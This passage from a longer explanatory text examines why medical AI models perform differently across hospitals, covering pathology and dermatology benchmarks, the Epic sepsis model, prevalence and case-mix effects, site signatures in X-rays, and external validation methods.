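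Anyone can download CPTAC, but it worked as a clean test because no developer had trained on it yet. Privacy helps only by keeping data out of training for longer. The four European cohorts also differ in how private they are. Kiel shares its slides on reasonable request, Milan decides case by case, and researchers must ask the study's leaders for the DACHS slides. Bern does not share data on individual patients.

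Routine slides can also have pen marks on them. Neidlinger and colleagues examined 50 random slides from each test cohort and found marks on 90% of those from DACHS, 22% of those from Bern and none elsewhere. Heatmaps of the regions behind each prediction showed that classifiers built on UNI, Virchow and two other models sometimes relied on the ink. The marks were equally common in every class, so classifiers could not use them to predict the label, and the researchers conclude that the effect was minimal. That is convincing for average performance, but the ink may still have harmed predictions for individual patients. When the models disagreed about which side of the colon a tumour came from, Virchow's classifier had focused on pen marks.

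### Routine slides in a designed sample

In *A Clinical Benchmark of Public Self-Supervised Pathology Foundation Models*, Campanella, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained and tested their classifiers entirely on hospital slides. Their preprint describes 20 tasks at two New York centres, Mount Sinai and Memorial Sloan Kettering. Nine tasks involve detecting a disease, and the other 11 involve predicting a biomarker or the response to treatment.

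For each task they drew 20 random splits, with 80% of the samples for training and 20% for testing. They used the same splits for every model, so differences between models can't come from one model getting an easier split. They trained every classifier twice on each split and averaged the two results. This is internal validation, because every classifier was trained and tested on slides from the same hospital. The team keeps the benchmark "live" by adding new foundation models and publishing the updated scores online.

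Campanella and colleagues write that hospital staff generated all the data in clinical operations "without further curation". This is true of the staining and scanning but not of the choice of slides. The breast cancer set has 1,998 slides, exactly 999 of them with cancer. The set for predicting oestrogen receptors has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative slides, although roughly three in four breast cancers are positive. The set for EGFR mutations at Memorial Sloan Kettering is closer to practice, because the team sampled 1,000 lung cancer slides at random, of which 307 were positive.

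The choice of slides can change the AUROC, though an even split alone doesn't. For the cancer slides in the breast set, the team used tissue blocks that had undergone the usual panel of biomarker tests, which pathologists normally order on blocks with plenty of tumour. For the cancer-free slides, it left out mastectomies and every case whose report mentioned cancer or carcinoma. Because this also excluded cases reported as "no evidence of carcinoma", it probably removed many benign slides that had looked suspicious enough for the pathologist to comment.

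Easy negatives raise the AUROC just as obvious pneumonias do. A model might rank a cancer above a plainly normal slide 99% of the time and above a benign lookalike 80% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.95 if a fifth of the cancer-free slides are lookalikes, and 0.99 if the selection removes all the lookalikes. In the benchmark, every model had an AUROC above 0.9 on every detection task, even a network pretrained on everyday photographs. The five newest models scored almost the same, though harder negatives might have separated them.

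The team used software to extract receptor test labels from the hospitals' pathology reports. For most of the other cancers, the labels came from the structured forms that pathologists fill in after an operation. These forms should produce fewer labeling errors than the free-text reports used to label the public X-ray sets, but the preprint gives no error rate for either source.

Another problem is that some of the competing models were trained on slides from the same hospitals that supplied the benchmark. Memorial Sloan Kettering supplied the slides for six of the tasks and the nearly 1.5 million slides used to train Virchow. Campanella and colleagues say they can't rule out an overlap between the two sets. They also entered two models of their own, trained on 423,563 slides from Mount Sinai, which supplied the other 14 tasks, and made sure that none of those training slides were in the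 benchmark.

That check deals with copies but not with the site signature, since Mount Sinai scanned the training and test slides on the same type of scanner. The smaller in-house model, with 22 million parameters, did about as well at detection as Prov-GigaPath, with 1.1 billion. Campanella and colleagues take this as a sign that size matters little for detection. But familiarity with the hospital's slides could also have helped the small model, and the benchmark can't separate the two explanations. Virchow did worse than UNI and Prov-GigaPath on lung cancer mutations, so any overlap did not put it ahead there.

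The team keeps the test slides private because developers who scrape public data for training would soon include them. Outsiders therefore have to trust a benchmark whose organisers also compete in it. The team planned an interface for others to submit models, which would reduce this problem without releasing any slides.

### Skin photographs from hospital consultations

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, tested five models that accept both images and text. They used three public photograph sets and 5,811 consultations, with 46,405 photographs, from the Yale New Haven hospitals between 2014 and 2023. Each model had to name the three most likely diagnoses, and its answer counted as correct if the reference diagnosis was among them. The researchers scored a sample of 2,000 cases from each dataset.

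GPT-4.1 and MedGemma date from 2025 and the other three models are older, so the newer models available in late 2026 would probably do better on all the datasets.

| Model | DermNet | Fitzpatrick17k | SCIN | Hospital, photo only | Hospital, photo and referral note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42.25% | 32.35% | 48.60% | 24.65% | 38.93% |
| MedGemma-4B | 26.55% | 20.00% | 39.50% | 13.35% | 28.75% |
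| InternVL | 7.70% | 4.15% | 20.25% | 8.25% | 21.45% |
| LLaVA-Med | 5.50% | 8.10% | 7.75% | 4.10% | 27.45% |
| SkinGPT-4 | 2.55% | 3.10% | 11.05% | 1.50% | 6.10% |

The paper's headline comparison is between GPT-4.1's 42.25% on public data and its 24.65% on hospital cases, but the public figure is for DermNet alone. The drop is 8 points from Fitzpatrick17k and 24 from SCIN, so its size depends on which public dataset is used. InternVL scored 8.25% on the hospital cases, slightly above its scores on DermNet and Fitzpatrick17k, although the paper states that every model did worse at the hospital.

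Jiang and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because the hospital data had severe and complex cases, open-ended diagnoses and inconsistent photographs. By their own figures, 44% of the hospital cases had a diagnosis on a list of urgent conditions, against about 19% in the public sets. GPT-4.1 was right on 19.5% of these severe hospital cases and 28.6% of the others. If the hospital data had the same share of severe cases as the public sets, the model would have scored 0.81 × 28.6 + 0.19 × 19.5 = 26.9%, only about two points more than it did. So severity, at least as the list defines it, explains little of the gap.

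Poor photography doesn't obviously explain it either. Four of the five models did best on SCIN, which consists of pictures that members of the public sent in after seeing web search advertisements. The hospital pictures may be better than those in ordinary referrals, since dermatology staff took some of them. One remaining possibility is the kinds of disease. The hospital cases were inpatients, many with drug reactions, and such patients are rare in public collections.

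The public sets have no notes, so comparing them with the photo-only hospital results keeps the models' input the same. But a dermatologist at Yale would also have the referring doctor's note, and with it every model did better on the hospital cases than on Fitzpatrick17k. The conclusion that benchmarks greatly overestimate clinical ability therefore holds for recognising a disease from a photo, but is less clear for the complete task, with both photo and note. GPT-4.1 scored 38.93% on that task, which is still far too low for a model to work alone.

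Part of the gain from the notes came from the referring doctors' own guesses. When the note suggested a skin diagnosis, adding it to the photograph raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.1% to 46.6%. In the other cases, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 32.2%. Of 1,000 cases without a suggested diagnosis, GPT-4.1 would get about 235 right from the photograph alone. After reading the note, it would get 77 of those wrong and 164 others right. In another version of the test, the researchers replaced the note with a short summary that a dermatologist had written when logging the case, and accuracy rose to 43.15%. The dermatologist recorded the diagnosis in the same log, so the wording of the summary may have given some of the answer away.

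A second language model, GPT-4o, graded the answers. Checked against dermatologists, it missed about a fifth of the correct answers, which means the true scores are probably somewhat higher. It missed nearly the same share on public and hospital cases, so the grading doesn't explain the gap.

### A private cohort with a public part

*CardioLens* (2026) tests 24 multimodal models on heart MRI scans from 585 patients at Beijing Anzhen Hospital. The models answer questions about single findings, write reports and choose a diagnosis. Software extracted the findings from reports that a senior radiologist had signed, and people checked them against the originals. The hospital allowed the researchers to publish the data of 100 patients, so outsiders can rerun part of the benchmark.

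The commercial models, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, ran only on those 100 patients, presumably because the hospital would not let the other images be sent to a company's servers. The open models ran on all 585. A private test can therefore exclude the strongest models. Yale avoided this by running GPT-4.1 in a computing environment that the hospital manages.

The two groups of patients don't have the same diseases.

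| Diagnosis | All 585 patients | Public 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal heart | 102 (18%) | 20 (20%) |
| Disease from blocked arteries | 156 (28%) | 45 (46%) |
| Other disease of the heart muscle | 295 (53%) | 33 (34%) |

The counts cover the 553 patients in the full cohort and the 98 in the public part who had one of these diagnoses. A model that always answered "other disease of the heart muscle" would be right 53% of the time on the full cohort and 34% on the public part. Some models came close to doing this. Gemma-4-31B gave this answer for 88% of the patients who had such a disease, 88% of those with blocked arteries and 53% of those with normal hearts. Even if all its other answers were correct, its accuracy would be 59% on the full cohort. If it gave this answer at the same rates for each diagnosis, its accuracy would be 45% on the public patients, a 14-point drop due only to the different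 mix of diagnoses.

Rare diseases are a bigger problem because the diagnosis score averages over disease types, and two of the five heart muscle diseases have only one patient each in the public part. Diagnosing one of those patients correctly raises balanced accuracy (the average recall over the five diseases) by 20 points. GPT-5's recall on the diagnosis tasks was 39% with one way of choosing the MRI slices and 18% to 20% with the two others. One or two patients could produce that difference.

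On single findings, the paper reports F1 scores, which combine missed findings and false ones, of about 58% for the open medical model Lingshu-7B and 50% for GPT-5. The two scores come from different groups of patients, but the researchers ran three open models on both groups and report strong agreement for single findings and for reports, so this comparison is probably sound. For diagnosis, the 100 patients are too few to rank a commercial model against an open one. Running the open models on the public part alone would give a fair comparison.

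### What outsiders can't check

Wu and colleagues measured how often private data or missing code makes a study hard to rerun. They collected 2,610 papers on AI in healthcare from 2018 to 2024, 528 from three specialist conferences and 2,082 from PubMed. The authors used private data or did not share their code in 74% of the papers. About 60% to 70% of the conference papers used public data, compared with 25% of the PubMed papers. Papers written only by company staff used public data more often than academic papers, perhaps because Wu and colleagues counted research hospitals as academic and hospitals have their own patient data.

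These figures come from the automatic text search described earlier, which was less reliable for datasets than for code. Of the 30 papers the researchers checked by hand, 15 used public data. The search found only nine of these and wrongly added one, so it put the share at 33% instead of 50%. For code, the search and the manual check each found seven papers, but only five were the same.

The undercount of public data doesn't mean that 74% is too high, because only seven of the 30 papers shared code. At least 23 (77%) therefore fail one of the two conditions, however many used public data. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. Some of the shared code might also not run, which would push the real figure up.

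The best-known dispute about this concerns the Google breast-screening model that Wu and colleagues use as their example. In January 2020, McKinney and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the model outperformed the original readers of mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK and 3,097 in the US. Its false-positive rate was 1.2 percentage points lower in the UK and 5.7 points lower in the US, and its false-negative rate was 2.7 and 9.4 points lower. They did not release the code, saying it depended on Google's internal systems.

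That October, Haibe-Kains and colleagues objected in the same journal that nobody could verify or build on the result without the code and the full training settings. They accepted that patient data sometimes have to stay private but argued that this did not justify withholding code. McKinney and colleagues replied with more detail on the training and argued that unrestricted access to a medical model could put patients at risk while questions of liability remained open.

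The reply gives a better reason for withholding the model from clinics than from researchers, who could have received it under an agreement. The data were also less closed than the argument suggests, because researchers could apply for the British images, though not the American ones. With the British images, another team could test its own method on women from the same source, but it still could not confirm Google's score.

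### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, the largest American vendor of hospital record systems, sold a model that warns staff about patients likely to develop it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on records from three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, but Epic had not published the model or the data.

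In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, in which 2,552 patients developed sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. Those 843 were 33% of all the sepsis cases, and only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time.

Timing explains much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Wong and colleagues counted only the scores that the model gave before sepsis began. When they also counted scores from the three hours afterwards, the AUROC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then doctors have often noticed the illness, so a warning is of little use to them. They have also ordered tests and drugs, and those orders are in the record that the model uses, where they hint at sepsis much as billing codes can reveal a death.

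Epic objected that the test had left out the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. Epic later announced that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients, according to Youssef, Pencina and colleagues in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*. In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic was also adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and making the model less dependent on doctors' antibiotic orders. The score of 0.63 describes the old version and is weak evidence of how a tuned one would perform.

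Youssef and colleagues see the case as a reason to test a model at every hospital before use and again at intervals. They argue that researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, so success on a few is weak evidence that a model will work at the next hospital. A model for predicting readmissions, they write, should arouse suspicion if it works equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, where patients, care and record-keeping differ. They suggest first running the model in silent mode, scoring current patients without showing anyone the results, and then comparing the scores with what happened.

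Testing a model on a hospital's own records answers the hospital manager's question better than any benchmark. It does less for everyone else, because a hospital that finds a poor result can switch the model off without telling anyone. The Michigan result became useful to other hospitals because the researchers published it. Youssef and colleagues propose tuning the model on data collected during the silent period. A hospital that does this has to divide the period, tuning the model on earlier patients and testing it on later ones.

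## Why the same model scores differently at another hospital

Suppose the hospital team sends its pneumonia detector to a second hospital without changing any settings, and the AUROC falls from 0.91 to 0.84. The model is the same, so the difference must come from the patients, the equipment, the labels or chance. The team needs to know which, because the remedies differ. Choosing a new alert threshold takes a few hundred labelled X-rays, while retraining takes far more. If the second hospital's patients are harder to diagnose, the model may not need fixing.

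Each cause changes some measures and not others. One of these measures is positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease. The table shows how the measures change when one thing changes and everything else stays the same.

| What changes | AUROC | Sensitivity and specificity | Positive predictive value | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
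| Case mix | Changes | Change | Changes | Can stay the same |
| Equipment, if it shifts every score equally | Same | Change | Changes | Changes |
| Equipment, if it hides detail | Falls | Change | Changes | Changes |
| Definition of the label | Changes | Change | Changes | Changes |
| Alert threshold | Same | Change | Changes | Same |
| Site signature the model relied on is missing | Falls | Change | Changes | Changes |

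### Prevalence

A model's positive predictive value depends on prevalence, the share of tested patients who have the disease. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, and a hospital runs it on 1,000 patients. If half of them are ill, the model flags 450 of the 500 ill patients and 50 of the 500 healthy ones, so 450 of its 500 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of 0.90. If only 5% are ill, it flags 45 of the 50 ill patients and 95 of the 950 healthy ones, so 45 of its 140 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of 0.32. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, but most of the alerts in the second case are false.

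A model's predicted risks can also be wrong at another hospital because the disease is more or less common there. Suppose an X-ray shows a pattern that is nine times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. Where half the patients have pneumonia, the odds before the X-ray are 1 to 1, and the pattern raises them to 9 to 1, a risk of 90%. Where 5% have it, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 9 to 19, a risk of 32%. A model trained at the first hospital would still report 90% at the second. The AUROC doesn't change, because the model still ranks the patients in the same order. The second hospital can correct the risks by dividing the model's odds by 19, provided that patients with pneumonia have similar X-rays at both hospitals and so do patients without it.

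In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays from the NIH and tested it on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They set the threshold separately on each test set to catch 95% of the pneumonias. The AUROC fell from 0.750 at the NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, but the positive predictive value rose from 0.015 to 0.401 because pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH images. Someone who compared only predictive values would have concluded that the model worked much better in New York.

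### Case mix

A larger share of obvious pneumonias alone could explain the invented public team's higher AUROC. The effect is stronger when healthy patients can be borderline too. Suppose a model ranks an ill patient above a healthy one in 99% of pairs where both are clear-cut, 90% where one is borderline and 60% where both are borderline. At a hospital where a fifth of each group is borderline, the AUROC is 0.64 × 0.99 + 0.32 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.60 = 0.95. At a hospital where three fifths of each group are borderline, it is 0.16 × 0.99 + 0.48 × 0.90 + 0.36 × 0.60 = 0.81.

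Sensitivity also changes with the case mix. If the model catches 98% of clear-cut pneumonias and 60% of borderline ones, its sensitivity is 0.90 at the first hospital and 0.75 at the second, where a larger share of the pneumonias are borderline. Textbook examples, including the one about prevalence above, hold sensitivity and specificity fixed, which is correct only if the case mix stays the same.

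Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients.

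That fits the example, since a higher prevalence can't by itself make a model rank patients less accurately. A hospital with more sepsis probably has sicker patients overall. But nine hospitals are too few to show which of the three characteristics matters most, because hospitals with many cancer patients also tend to have many patients with several illnesses.

The second version of the model shows a similar pattern. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, just after each had switched it on. To make the systems comparable, they found the score threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

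| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The Michigan and Oregon data came from large referral centres, which receive complicated cases from elsewhere. Emory's data included community hospitals, and MetroHealth is a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. Sepsis that starts before the patient arrives tends to be easier to recognise than sepsis that develops in someone who is already very ill, which would explain the higher AUROCs in the last two columns.

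MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower predictive value than Oregon, because a smaller share of its patients had sepsis. At Oregon's prevalence, MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity would have given a predictive value of about 0.5. Each system had also tuned the model on its own past patients, so the four columns show results for slightly different models, which may explain some of the variation.

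### How the hospital defines and counts the disease

A model can score differently at another hospital because the two hospitals define a condition such as sepsis differently. One of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the score of 0.63 in the earlier Michigan test was below Epic's own figures partly because Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) isolates the effect of the definition by testing one model in one health system against several definitions. The model's ranking of patients, its predictive value and the length of its advance warning all varied substantially. Scores may differ even between hospitals that use the same official definition. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) found in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III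 definitions markedly influences predictive performance* that small differences in how researchers apply the definition have large effects.

The way a model's scores are counted can affect its measured performance more than the hospital where it is tested. The Epic sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated its second version on 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. When they counted each stay once, using the highest score before sepsis began, the AUROC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5%. When they counted every score separately, the AUROC was 0.62 and the positive predictive value was 4%.

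If a patient has 40 scores before developing sepsis and only one is above the threshold, the first method counts one success, while the second counts one success and 39 misses. The first method also favours the model by counting a high score as a success even if it came days too early to be useful. The gap of 0.24 between the two methods is more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the four health systems, so a manager needs to know which method produced a published figure before comparing it with a local one.

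Image labels vary too. Zech and colleagues' software marked a Mount Sinai X-ray as pneumonia whenever the radiologist had raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sources. They think this contributed to Mount Sinai's pneumonia prevalence of 34.2%, along with the fact that most of its images were portable scans of patients too ill to go to the radiology department.

*From pre-training to downstream performance* (Krones, 2026) tested models trained on NIH chest X-rays on two sets from Stanford. One model had an AUROC of 0.749 on 38,240 images and 0.861 on 234 images that experts had labelled by hand. Better labels probably explain part of the difference, but the second set is small, and its images may also have been easier.

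### Equipment, workflow and time

If a new scanner's darker images lower every patient's score by the same amount, a new threshold corrects the error. But changing the threshold can't restore the model's ranking of patients if that ranking gets worse because the scanner blurs faint shadows.

Differences of this kind also exist within single hospitals. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand, after a network had distinguished the two departments' images without error.

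A hospital's workflow can affect which patients are included in the test. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the second version's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory, so the speed of each hospital's laboratory affected its result.

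A model's score can also fall within the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024), Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues trained a model to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays from one institution. Its AUROC was 0.76 on patients from February 2020 to February 2021 and 0.67 on a second set whose collection ended in January 2022.

Departments within a hospital also differ. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) reports that 95% of the clinical variables studied had a statistically significant link to sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, compared with 38% in its intensive care unit. Some of that gap could come from differences in patient numbers, since smaller groups yield fewer significant results. But lactate was the only variable with a consistent link in all nine departments.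 Fixed-rule scoring systems also did worse in departments where their variables were less informative, while machine learning models were less affected.

### The threshold, and a drop taken apart

A poorly placed threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for recognising COVID-19 on chest scans whose AUROC barely changed at a new source, from 0.91 to 0.90. Its sensitivity fell from 88% to 83% and its specificity rose from 87% to 91%, as would happen if the threshold were slightly too high for the new patients. In another study the paper describes, a model for detecting neck fractures kept its sensitivity (85% and 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. Moving the threshold can't explain that, because a lower threshold would also have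 caught more fractures. The new patients were older, so their scans without fractures may have been harder to tell from scans with fractures.

In *CalibCause*, Sulman, Jamil and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a drop in score a threshold causes. Their model grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) on photographs of the eye. They used 51,310 images from three public collections: EyePACS, DDR from China and APTOS from India. They scored the model by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the reference grades and 0 for chance agreement, and which penalises a two-grade error four times as much as a one-grade error.

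The model scored 0.746 on EyePACS test images when trained on all three collections, and 0.524 on the same images when trained on only DDR and APTOS. Using the same test images matters because EyePACS is a hard collection. A model trained and tested on DDR alone scored 0.935, and comparing 0.524 with that score would have greatly exaggerated the drop from moving to a new collection.

Sulman and colleagues tested how much of the 0.222 drop they could recover without retraining, using 200 labelled EyePACS images that were not in the test set. For each image, they calculated an average grade weighted by the model's probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for grades 0 to 4 give 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.7. Four cut-points then turn the average into a grade, so 1.7 becomes grade 2 if the cut-point between grades 1 and 2 is 1.5, and grade 1 if it is 1.8. They chose the cut-points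 that gave the best agreement on the 200 images, and repeated this with 30 random samples.

New cut-points raised the score from 0.524 to 0.597 on average. As a control, the same procedure raised the score of the model trained on EyePACS only from 0.746 to 0.757. The gap between the two models therefore narrowed by a little over a quarter, from 0.222 to 0.160.

The remaining 0.160 has at least two possible causes that the experiment could not separate. Leaving out EyePACS removed about two thirds of the training images, and a model trained on less data would probably have done worse anywhere. The EyePACS photographs may also look different from the others. To distinguish these causes, Sulman and colleagues would have had to train a model on images from all three collections, cut down to the size of the training set without EyePACS, but they did not run that control.

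Sulman and colleagues attribute the recovered part of the lost performance to EyePACS graders drawing the boundaries between grades in different places. The experiment does not establish this, because new cut-points would also compensate for a camera that pushes the model's scores up or down, or for a different mix of grades. The size of the recovery also depended on the model. A variant that used no human quality labels rose from 0.533 to 0.621, whereas a plain network rose only from 0.547 to 0.565. These figures come from one held-out collection and one training run per model, and they draw no conclusion from the plain network's smaller gain. The advice to refit the cut-points still holds, since labelling 200 images takes little work compared with retraining.

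### A model that recognises the hospital

X-rays, like the pathology slides, carry a site signature. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify where an X-ray came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the left or right side, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the source.

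A pneumonia model trained on data from two hospitals can use the hospital as a clue if pneumonia is more common at one of them. Zech and colleagues trained a model on data from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It had an AUROC of 0.931 on a test set pooled from both, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part, 0.733 on the NIH part and 0.815 on data from Indiana. The pooled score is higher because it includes pairs of patients from different hospitals, which a model can often rank correctly by recognising the hospital.

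Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled set. About 92% of the pneumonias in that set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. The ranking therefore correctly orders about 73% of pairs made up of one patient with pneumonia and one without. In about 25% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital. These ties count as half right, which brings the total to roughly 0.86.

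Zech and colleagues then tested the effect by building five training groups of 20,000 patients. Each group had half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
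| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose as the hospital an X-ray came from became a better predictor of pneumonia. The fall in Indiana is less certain because that set contained only 39 pneumonias. The 95% interval there ran from 0.645 to 0.819 when pneumonia cases were evenly divided between the training hospitals, and from 0.552 to 0.730 when the division was most uneven. The study is eight years old and used small images and a type of network that newer models have since outperformed, but any model trained on hospitals with different prevalences can still use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. A model trained at a single hospital can take a similar shortcut, since 41% of portable X-rays from Mount Sinai's wards showed pneumonia, compared with 33% from its emergency department.

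### How often scores fall

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms from studies published between January 2015 and April 2021 that had both internal and external results. Of these, 70 (81%) performed worse on the external data. Performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms and by at least 0.10 for 21. No characteristic of the studies explained the size of the fall, so a reader could not have used a paper's design to predict how well its algorithm would perform elsewhere. The review covers an earlier generation of models, and only those whose developers had tested them elsewhere and published the result.

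Newer reviews are smaller and less conclusive. Suleman and colleagues found only six eligible studies from 2022 to mid-2025. They report a median drop in AUROC of about 0.03, but only four of the six studies gave an AUROC for both settings. They also conclude that specificity fell most, although it rose in two of the four studies that reported it. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (2026) covers models that predict whether treatment before surgery has eliminated a tumour. Internal AUROCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026, while external ones drifted down. This trend is weak evidence because there were only 16 external results, but it gives no sign that the problem is going away.

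Most papers do not report an external test. In *Show and tell*, Marconi and Cabitza (2025) searched nine leading medical informatics journals for machine learning articles from 2010 to 2023 and found that 3.7% mentioned external validation. Of those 239 articles, 232 appeared in the last five years of the period. The true share among papers that present a model is probably higher, because they searched for phrases such as "external validation" only in titles, abstracts and keywords, and the total includes papers with no diagnostic model to test.

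### A different population or a worse model

In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray and colleagues (2015) proposed a three-step method to tell whether a score changed because the patients are different or because the model has become less accurate. They illustrated it with a model for diagnosing blood clots in the deep veins.

First, researchers measure how much the two groups of patients differ. They can train a simple model to guess a patient's group from the patient's characteristics and outcome. An AUROC near 0.5 means the groups are nearly the same, so the external test shows only that the result can be reproduced on similar patients. A high AUROC means the groups differ, so a good result is evidence that the model can work in a new setting. Researchers also compare the average and spread of the predicted risks on the log-odds scale.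 A smaller spread means the new patients are more alike and therefore harder to rank by risk.

In the second step, the researchers measure the model's AUROC and calibration in the new group and use those differences to interpret the results. In the third, they adjust the model if necessary. They start with its average predicted risk and re-estimate the rest of the model only if that is not enough.

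A model's AUROC depends on how widely patients' risks are spread, even when its predictions are correct. Suppose that the predicted risks are correct at both hospitals, and that at the first, half the patients have a risk of 90% and half 10%. An ill patient is then in the high-risk half 90% of the time, and a healthy patient is in the low-risk half 90% of the time. The model orders 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs correctly and ties on 18%, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. At the second hospital the risks are 70% and 30%, and the same calculation gives 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.70. The model is no worse there, because 0.70 is the highest AUROC that correct risks can give for these patients. An observed AUROC of 0.60 would mean that the model had become worse. The calculation requires correct risks, so researchers have to adjust for prevalence first.

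When the risks aren't available, a model trained at the new hospital can be a rough substitute. Krones's best model on NIH X-rays scored about 0.07 lower on the larger Stanford set than on the NIH set, for the same five findings. In Rafferty and Rajan's experiment, a network trained and tested at Stanford also scored 0.07 lower than the same type of network trained and tested at the NIH. The two studies used different networks and findings, but the similar gaps suggest that Stanford's images or labels are harder for any model, and that much of the drop in Krones's study did not come from moving the model. Likewise, a higher score at a new hospital may reflect easier images or labels, as when Krones's model scored 0.820 at the NIH and 0.914 in Hanoi.

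Debray and colleagues' first step, comparing the two groups of patients, needs care with images. A network can tell NIH images from Mount Sinai images almost perfectly by the site signature, so comparing pixels would make the groups look different even if the patients were identical. It is better to compare age, sex, severity and how each patient came to be tested. For this comparison, a hospital that buys a commercial model needs at least a summary of the training patients from the vendor.

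The framework also cannot detect a change in how cases are labeled. If the second hospital records pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentions the possibility, the model will seem worse there even if it is as accurate as before. The pneumonia team could check for this by asking one group of radiologists to relabel a few hundred X-rays from both hospitals, without telling them which hospital each came from.

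## Whether the better method at one hospital is better at the next

The previous examples followed one model from hospital to hospital. The two pneumonia teams also want to know whether method B will beat method A at another hospital if it beats A on the public X-rays.

The teams could test whether A or B is better across hospitals in two ways. Each hospital could train both from scratch on some of its patients and test them on others, or the teams could train A and B once and send the finished models, unchanged, to every hospital. Retraining compares the methods, while sending finished models compares the products a hospital would buy. The two tests can favor different methods. For example, if B learns the quirks of a scanner better than A does, B will win at every hospital that trains it on local images, but it may lose where a finished copy is used with a different scanner.

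### Twelve algorithms retrained at two hospitals

Pollet and McDermott retrained 12 algorithms for health records, first released between 2016 and 2025. They rebuilt each one so that it could train on any MEDS dataset to answer any yes-or-no question. AI coding agents running Claude Opus 5 wrote the new versions, one agent per algorithm, all under the same instructions and checks. The data came from MIMIC-IV and NWICU, a public intensive care database from Northwestern with 25,923 people.

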